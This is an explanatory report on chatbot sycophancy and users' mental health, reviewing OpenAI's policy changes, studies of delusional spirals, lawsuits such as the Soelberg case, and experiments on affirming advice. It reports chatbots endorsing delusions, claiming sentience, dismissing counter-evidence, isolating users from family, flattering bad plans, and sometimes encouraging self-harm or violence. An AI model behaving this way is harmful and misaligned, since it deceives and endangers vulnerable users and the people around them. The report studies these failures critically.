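OpenAI published two sample replies. In one, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear without affirming the belief, and tells the user plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It suggests ways to calm down, asks whether the user would talk to a professional or a trusted person, and gives a crisis number. It then continues the conversation instead of refusing, asking what feels most frightening.

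The sample reply is long, with several headings and lists, which is a lot to read in a panic. It also attributes the experience mainly to stress. That is kind, but a belief that others are inserting thoughts into one's mind is a classic symptom of psychosis and calls for prompt assessment. A clinician might reasonably want the reply to urge assessment more strongly.

In the other sample, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. Many companion apps would have used the same remark to deepen the attachment.

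### Remembering danger and alerting someone

ChatGPT's moderation system had apparently assessed Adam Raine's last photograph without considering the months of messages before it. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which record signs of risk so that the model can consider them later. OpenAI limited the summaries to self-harm and harm to others. In its internal tests, everyday replies stayed much the same, and users had no meaningful preference between versions with and without the summaries.

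That result suggests that ordinary users won't be bothered by them, but users' preferences don't show whether they help someone in danger. A summary could also make false alarms last longer. Someone who once wrote about suicide for a novel, or who had a terrible week and recovered, may not want that to shape every later conversation.

Safety summaries help the model respond but do not alert another person. Parental controls and the trusted contact feature for adults can alert someone the user knows, without OpenAI calling the emergency services on people who may be in no danger. Neither feature helps an isolated adult who has no one to name as a contact.

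### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving users two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explained that some businesses and schools could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Software developers could still build on it.

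OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% figure refers to all users, most of them could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of such a large user base is probably several hundred thousand people. A few months earlier, OpenAI had found signs of emotional reliance in 0.15% of its weekly users and had thought that group big enough to justify retraining its default model. Some people may be in both groups, but the published figures don't show how many.

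OpenAI had reasonable safety grounds for retiring GPT-4o. It had spent months making its newer models safer for people in distress, while subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Raine suit. Routing reduced that risk but relied on detecting which messages were sensitive. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it cited low use and said that its newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o. It did not mention safety as a reason.

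OpenAI had added a choice of tones, including a "Friendly" one, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less "overly cautious or preachy" language, a sign that some users had found the corrected models too guarded. Training a model to be warm has tended to make it more sycophantic too. To offer GPT-4o's manner without its excessive agreement, OpenAI would need to test whether a model on the warmest setting still challenges a user who is wrong.

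People who confide in ChatGPT now have to get used to a new model every few months. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, which it had shaped partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o, on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. It retired GPT-5.5 in October. GPT-5.6 Sol, which arrived in ChatGPT on 9 July, is due to be removed on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). By comparison, GPT-4o lasted about 21 months, with a brief interruption in August 2025.

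### What users missed, and what annoyed them

Many people posted publicly about the change in the months after GPT-5's release. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. They searched for 73 words connected with sycophancy, then sorted the discussions by theme.

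Flattery irritated many users, who had worked out ways to detect it. Some compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots. One tested it with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person to see whether its opinion would change. In around 9.5% of the discussion, users expressed serious concern, especially that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts or bad decisions, and about 1.4% of the discussion dealt with addiction.

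But users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies. Noshin and colleagues conclude that the effects of sycophancy depend on the situation and that eliminating it entirely may be misguided.

They are right that something valuable could be lost. But they define sycophancy broadly, as tailoring replies to users' apparent preferences, beliefs or self-image, which can include much ordinary validation. If a correction removes that validation as well as agreement with bad plans, users have a fair complaint. The posts show that people valued affirming replies, but not whether those replies helped anyone recover. The percentages also describe discussions found by searching for words such as "flattery", so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

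Users disagreed about which model was worst. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, while one person with anxiety complained that GPT-5 "agrees with everything" and supplied illness statistics that fed their spiraling worry. Another remembered GPT-4o's April release as objective and said the flattery began in May, almost the reverse of OpenAI's account. This may just reflect faulty memory or confusion about versions, or it may reflect real differences, since the same model behaves differently with different people. OpenAI had conceded after the rollback that no single default personality could suit everyone.

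Posts like these are also weak evidence of what losing a confidant does to someone. Vecchione and colleagues treat model updates as a source of rupture in long relationships with chatbots, and their interviews suggest that people with no one else to talk to would be hurt most. One participant, whose main way to talk through feelings was a bot, said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." The clearest evidence of harm comes from Replika's abrupt update in 2023. GPT-4o's users were different, and most did not treat it as a partner, but some probably reacted in a similar way. Two weeks' notice was better than none, but OpenAI could have offered the most attached users a longer overlap, or had the old model help them prepare for the change.

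### What the Model Spec asks of ChatGPT

OpenAI revised the Model Spec several times during these events. The document describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and in the October edition, *Model Spec* (2025), the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. Some of the rules are root-level, so neither developers nor users can switch them off, while others are defaults that a user can override.

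In February 2025 the spec had a rule against encouraging self-harm, one on supporting users in discussions of mental health, and one against sycophancy. The sycophancy rule was a user-level default, which users could override, so someone who explicitly asked for praise could get it. That is harmless when the request is for a birthday poem, but much less so for the user who wanted to celebrate hunger.

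According to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI announced that the October 2025 revision extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under the revision, ChatGPT should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs, and should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A new root-level section required it to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. ChatGPT's advice to Adam Raine not to confide in his mother would break that rule. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Over-affirmation often starts with such a premise, for example a lonely person's certainty that nobody would miss them.

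The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

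The updated Model Spec's text on sycophancy comes close to describing what went wrong in April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. It also warns against a model privately deciding what someone really wants. ChatGPT should consider how the user might react to facts they have overlooked or to having more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it, but should leave the decision to them.

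OpenAI's release note for this edition lists no change to the rules on self-harm, so those of October 2025 presumably still apply. They are in tension with the emphasis on letting people decide. ChatGPT is right to let an adult send a foolish email after a warning, but when someone has calmly decided to die, it must put preventing harm first, even though that is also the person's decision. Between these cases are people who want to stop their medication, leave a marriage or cut off their parents, and ChatGPT has to work out from text alone how much danger they are in. Mowshowitz's main criticism, which points to a serious gap for emotional support, is that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

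Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and on loving humanity, which the company had classed as style guidance. A model can follow every remaining rule and still be blunt, and the protests over GPT-4o showed how much some users care whether a model is blunt or kind.

Eighteen months after the rollback, on the day it published the new spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter replies with less "overly flattering language". The change applied to people who use ChatGPT for free, without signing in or on the cheaper Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only from the fallback model that takes over when they reach their message limit. Flattering language is the easier part of the problem to fix, because a model can stop calling a bad plan brilliant and still help the user carry it out.

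## Chat logs of users who became delusional

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. After weeks of talking to a chatbot, some users have become convinced that they had discovered new physics, that the chatbot was conscious, or that someone was watching them. Researchers call this a delusional spiral because the user's conviction and the chatbot's agreement seem to reinforce each other.

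*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., March 2026), from a Stanford-led team, was the first close study of chatbot conversations with users who became delusional. It analysed the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, a total of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, and GPT-5 for another 12%. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional replies, but there was too little data from it to compare the two models.

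### How the researchers found and coded the logs

Some participants answered a survey that asked for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users become delusional. A few participants' logs also dominate the data. One participant's log makes up 31% of the messages, while five participants supplied a single conversation each.

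The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes. Each code describes something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so the team used an LLM, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each message fitted each code, with the three previous messages as context.

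To check the results, three people judged each of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini agreed with the majority 78% of the time. It missed few real examples, but people confirmed only 183 of the 299 messages it had flagged. The task was hard for people too, since all three gave the same answer for only 74% of the messages.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of chatbot messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
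|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had written | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

Moore and colleagues report markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, though they give the figure as more than 70% in a chart caption. They count restating a user's words and reassuring them as sycophancy, but much of that is only validation. The study also had no comparison group, so GPT-4o may have praised the ideas of users who weren't delusional just as often.

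The figure for endorsed delusions is a better measure of over-affirmation, and it is troubling on its own. On average, nearly three in ten of the chatbots' messages endorsed something impossible or wildly implausible, about twice the rate in the users' own messages (15.5%). The figure for grand significance is much less certain. If people would confirm only 4 in every 13 flagged messages across all the logs, the true share would be about 12% rather than 37.5%, although 13 messages are too few to correct the figure reliably.

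### How a spiral forms

The examples below come from several different logs, and few users would have gone through every step in this order.

Many delusional spirals began with ordinary conversations. One user wanted career advice, another was writing a screenplay, and others were discussing physics or ideas for inventions. When a user described a device for storing magnetic energy, the chatbot replied, "You've essentially outlined a system", and listed what the system did. A summary like this can make a rough idea look like a finished design.

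Moore and colleagues repeatedly noticed the chatbot rephrasing a user's idea, extending it, and telling the user that they were unusual for having thought of it. For example, when one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy" and offered to explore it further.

Users came back with more conviction and sometimes acted on it. One came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, partly because the chatbot had explained some physics incorrectly. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it.

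Contrary evidence could have ended a spiral at this point, but chatbots sometimes explained it away. When a test of one user's idea failed, the chatbot said that the failure "does not mean your idea is wrong" and that they were still in the first phase of verification. When another user brought articles and the opinions of people they knew, the chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others "have worked very hard to suppress". Someone who believes that starts to see a friend's objection as part of the cover-up.

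It is unclear how often chatbots dismissed counter-evidence. Gemini flagged 2.7% of chatbot messages for this, but people confirmed no examples in the 20 messages they checked for it.

A user doesn't have to be foolish or ill to be misled this way. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things could still lead this user into a delusional spiral by choosing which facts to mention.

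Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is plotting against them. Of ten relevant facts, five double the odds of a plot and five halve them, so someone who saw all ten would still think the chance was 10%. If a chatbot mentions only the five incriminating facts and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user's odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or a 78% chance. Because all five facts are true, training a model not to make things up would not prevent every spiral.

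### Who drives the spiral?

The same 19 logs offer some evidence about whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. The effect of each earlier message fades at a rate the model estimates. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed chatbots to influence users than when it allowed only users to influence chatbots.

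The table converts their average estimates into odds. The half-life is how many turns the affected party takes before a message loses half its influence.

| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Typical effect on the odds of another one | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 3.0 times | 2.5 |
| User on themselves | 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 |

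A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot at first, but the effect faded almost at once, so its average effect is the smallest in the table. The effects of the chatbot's own messages lasted longer and so built up. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion on every turn, the combined influence on its next reply would level off at about four times that of a single message. If the user did the same, the combined influence on the chatbot would level off at only 1.3 times. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, because the user gives it a push and it then keeps the delusion going.

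If so, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a model can keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its own earlier replies, even when the user is no longer pressing it. Mehta and colleagues therefore want developers to test both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

In the model, chatbots' messages help to predict what users write next, but this doesn't prove that chatbots caused anyone's delusions. A shared topic could produce some of the same pattern. For example, if a user and a chatbot spend an afternoon discussing a time machine, both will write delusional messages for as long as the subject lasts. Testing whether chatbots cause delusions would require randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or don't encourage them, which would be unethical. Jared Moore told Futurism that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play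 a role in" delusional spirals.

The logs also can't show what the chatbots should have said instead, because Mehta and colleagues modelled endorsements of delusions but not corrections. They note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so if a chatbot had bluntly told users they were wrong, they might have stopped talking to it without changing their minds.

### Love, sentience and long conversations

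At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in return, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

Moore and colleagues also counted how many messages remained in a conversation after each message. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative point. Affection may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have talked longer and declared their love more often. The analysis did not adjust for differences between users, so a few devoted people with very long conversations could account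 for much of the result.

Several members of the team have since urged lawmakers to ensure that chatbots say clearly that they are not sentient and don't form "romantic or platonic relationships" with users (Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*). The case for honesty about sentience is strong, since the false belief that the chatbot was sentient was central to about half of the logs. There is a much weaker case for banning friendliness, because when people checked the messages that Gemini had flagged as platonic affection from the chatbot, they confirmed one in six. A ban could also remove some of the warmth that makes lonely users feel heard.

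### Replies to thoughts of suicide and violence

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so these results describe very few people.

When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbots acknowledged their painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

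The chatbots did worse when users talked about hurting other people. They validated the feelings behind the threat in 59.6% of cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%. According to the paper's introduction and one of its charts, they encouraged violence in a third of cases. The main text gives 17%, which may be a mistake, since that is also the rounded figure for discouraging violence.

Even the correct figure would be uncertain, because the researchers verified the users' messages by hand but relied on Gemini to code the replies. In the accuracy check, people confirmed only three of the ten messages Gemini had flagged for facilitating violence and three of the ten it had flagged for self-harm. Gemini may be more accurate on replies to an explicit threat, where the meaning is plainer. There is little doubt about at least one example, in which a user wanted to kill people at an AI company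 because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, in the home they shared. Police said that Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself. He had worked in the technology industry. Police reports going back to late 2018, long before he used ChatGPT, describe alcohol problems and suicide attempts.

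Some of Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT are public because he posted hours of video of himself scrolling through them. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had been chosen for a divine purpose. It affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, it told him he had a good eye and linked symbols on the receipt to his mother and a demon.

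These replies restate and expand a user's ideas much as those in the 19 logs do. Most of those users had delusions about physics, consciousness or a romance with the chatbot, but Soelberg's were about his mother, Adams, who lived in the same house. Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know what it was telling her son.

The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. Her estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history, so outsiders don't know whether he ever mentioned a plan. If he didn't, a filter for threats would have found nothing, and the only way ChatGPT could have helped was to stop agreeing that his mother was an enemy.

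The estate's lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody else and never suggested that he see a mental health professional. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. It pointed to its work on recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support, but did not address the merits of the case. Microsoft, which the estate is also suing, did not immediately comment.

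Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court in December 2025, alleging that neither death would have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because of the similar case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that he considered whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling did not decide either question. Given Soelberg's earlier illness, ChatGPT is unlikely to have created his problems from nothing, but it could have turned a vague suspicion about his mother into a settled belief.

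### Is "AI psychosis" an illness?

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging* (Hudon, 2026), a psychiatrist's commentary, describes the term as shorthand, not a formal diagnosis. Most of the 97 respondents to an early 2026 survey of digital psychiatry specialists also rejected it as a diagnostic category, though they took the clinical concerns seriously (JMIR Publications, *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*).

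One objection to the term "psychosis" is that it doesn't match the symptoms. Psychosis often involves hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin reviewed reported cases and found clear delusions but none of the other symptoms that would suggest a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. His later review, published in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026, concluded that chatbots may encourage delusional thinking, especially in vulnerable people. That review drew on media reports, and journalists tend to choose the most striking cases.

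Sceptics think chatbots mostly supply new content for an old illness. They argue that people who become psychotic today talk about AI because it is all around them, and that they would have fallen ill anyway. This is probably true of some. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later appeared in delusions in the same way. But a chatbot, unlike television, can agree with a user's particular suspicion and adapt what it says next to their reply.

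Others see the chatbot as a possible trigger. Stephan Taylor, chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan, points out in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often begins when something stressful happens to a person with an underlying vulnerability. Taylor is worried because 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at around that age. This overlap also makes the trigger theory hard to test, since many young people will have their first episode while using a chatbot by coincidence.

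A chatbot might also strengthen an existing belief. Many people hold odd beliefs loosely, and clinicians become concerned when someone is preoccupied with one, fully convinced of it or distressed by it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that hours of agreement could increase both preoccupation and conviction, turning a harmless idea into a clinical problem.

There is little evidence for an entirely new illness. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a woman who became psychotic for the first time while intensively using a chatbot, which had reassured her with the words in the title. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but three months later she relapsed and briefly returned to hospital. She had carried on using chatbots before the relapse, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, which can themselves cause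 psychosis. She had been short of sleep before the first episode too, so this one case can't show whether the chatbot was responsible for either episode.

Using hospital records avoids one weakness of the Stanford study, because patients don't have to volunteer. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, who reviewed psychiatrists' notes from a large health service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The notes mention chatbots only when a patient brought them up or a psychiatrist asked, so the true number could be higher. The notes also record clinicians' suspicions, which don't prove harm.

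Psychiatrists may not need a single explanation for every case. *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, by Lehrer, summarises a typology proposed by Flathers, Roux and Torous that sorts cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot can be a catalyst for new symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a co-author of a harmful story, or the subject of the delusion. On the public record, Soelberg's case fits the amplifier and co-author roles better than the catalyst role. The chatbot might have been a catalyst for the woman in the case report, if the stimulants and lack of sleep were not enough to make her ill on their own.

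## Experiments on what affirming advice does to people

Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to chatbots that encourage delusions, but they can assign them to chatbots that take sides in ordinary quarrels, such as one over whether someone was wrong to leave a sibling off a party guest list.

The best-known study of this kind is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often models side with the user, then ran three experiments on how people respond.

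### How often models side with the user

The team tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that a columnist or a Reddit user had already answered.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The team used only posts whose authors the readers had judged to be in the wrong.
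- 6,560 sentences in which people mention doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, an LLM judged whether each reply endorsed the user's action, objected to it, endorsed it only by implication, or did none of these. Two students who checked a sample agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply endorsed or objected, but only 49% when using all four categories. Cheng and colleagues therefore dropped the unclear replies and calculated endorsements as a share of the rest. For the Reddit quarrels, they had each model give only a verdict.

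On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models did so in 87% on average, which is more than twice as often and a gap of 48 percentage points. The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is also a gap in percentage points. It combines the advice requests with the Reddit quarrels, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

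These percentages leave out the unclear replies, which were most of them. The full counts are in the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). With the unclear replies included, GPT-4o endorsed the user's action in 19% of its replies and people did so in 12% of theirs, a much smaller gap. But people objected in 19% of their replies and GPT-4o in only 2%. GPT-4o's failure to tell users they were wrong was a bigger problem than its praise. GPT-5 had both problems, endorsing the user's action in 39% of its replies and objecting in 4%.

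The human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, and may be blunter than a friend's. A model could therefore affirm people far more than these answers did without being more indulgent than a kind friend.

The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels. The human figure is 0% because the team picked only posts that readers had condemned. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so this result shows that the models failed to match the readers' judgment, but it doesn't by itself show that they lean towards the user. The models endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. This set had no human comparison.

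The models rarely told users they were "right". When one user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model answered that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Because this language sounds like analysis, the endorsement is harder to notice than flattery.

The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, before OpenAI's October redesign of ChatGPT. Companies have since replaced most of the models, so the percentages may no longer describe the ones people use. The experiments on how people respond to affirmation should go out of date more slowly.

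### What one affirming reply does

Cheng and colleagues recruited 2,405 American adults for three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from r/AmITheAsshole. One dilemma involved a man who told his siblings at Christmas that his wife was pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, heard the news and cried for the rest of the day. Each participant read a randomly chosen reply that either defended what they had done or told them they were in the wrong.

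In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The team instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases. Given the same conversations, the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people about as often as the affirming version did, so that version was a fair stand-in for a commercial chatbot.

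Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The team combined these last ratings into one score for willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how much the affirmed group's averages differed from those of the group whose actions the reply criticised.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
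|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic test. Affirmed participants' willingness to repair was 10% lower there, which implies averages of roughly 4.4 for them and 4.9 for the others. Affirmed participants were still slightly inclined to make amends. Participants with an imagined dilemma also wrote a message to the other person, in which 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

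A friendly tone made no difference to how people judged themselves. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them no more than the same reply labelled as AI. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably do little to protect them from the effects of its agreement.

One likely reason for the effect is that the affirming replies rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, so people heard mostly about their own reasons and had little cause to apologise. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of affirming replies mentioned the other person's view, while the critical version mentioned it much more often.

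#### Compared with what?

Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap between the two groups came from affirmation making people self-righteous and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

For the real quarrels, the team deliberately chose situations in which either side might be in the right, and the critical chatbot condemned participants whatever had happened. Some of them had probably done nothing wrong, and if the chatbot made them more willing to apologise, it did not improve their judgement. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm in this respect, because readers had agreed that the person was at fault.

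#### Did people notice?

Stanford University reported that participants called the affirming and critical versions of the AI objective "at the same rate". This finding comes from participants' own descriptions of the AI, not from a rating. About 7% of those with the affirming version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical version. More than nine in ten in each group didn't mention objectivity, so the comparison is weak evidence of what most people thought. Some participants still took plain agreement for an impartial opinion. In the experiment with human and AI labels, affirmation also had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

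In the live chats, people rated the affirming chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and morality more.

### Three weeks of affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,075 American adults. One lasted three weeks, which is useful because most people who confide in a chatbot do it more than once. They also compared an affirming version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, a comparison missing from the Science study. A second model removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

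The researchers first asked people what support they wanted. People valued understanding and recognition much more from those close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. When another group talked to the two chatbots, the affirming one scored higher on the understanding and recognition that people had mainly wanted from those close to them, but no higher on information.

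In the next experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots and then predicted how a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood. The effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the affirming group would expect more effort than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time. The affirming group also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, which could mean that they never raise it with the friend, partner or relative.

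The three-week experiment split 1,364 people into four groups, which used an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, mostly about something they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over the three weeks, the affirming group rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Both groups were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but the gap was smaller in the affirming group.

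A difference of 0.19 points is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow, level off or fade after three months. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. But the results are consistent with one another. Over the three weeks, people in the affirming group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. They felt no less understood by other people than the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the chatbot had come to make them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did.

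In another experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with an affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one, and considered the other person's perspective no less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes in the Science study, but this result strengthens the suspicion that criticism accounted for a good part of the gap they found.

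Finally, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

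### Why warm models agree more, and what distress does

A friendly tone made no difference in the imagined dilemmas, where the researchers kept the content of the replies the same. But training a model to sound friendly may also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep their meaning, then trained five models on the results. They asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

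Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points in the main analysis, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more so, which suggests that warmth, not retraining itself, caused the warm models' loss of accuracy. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

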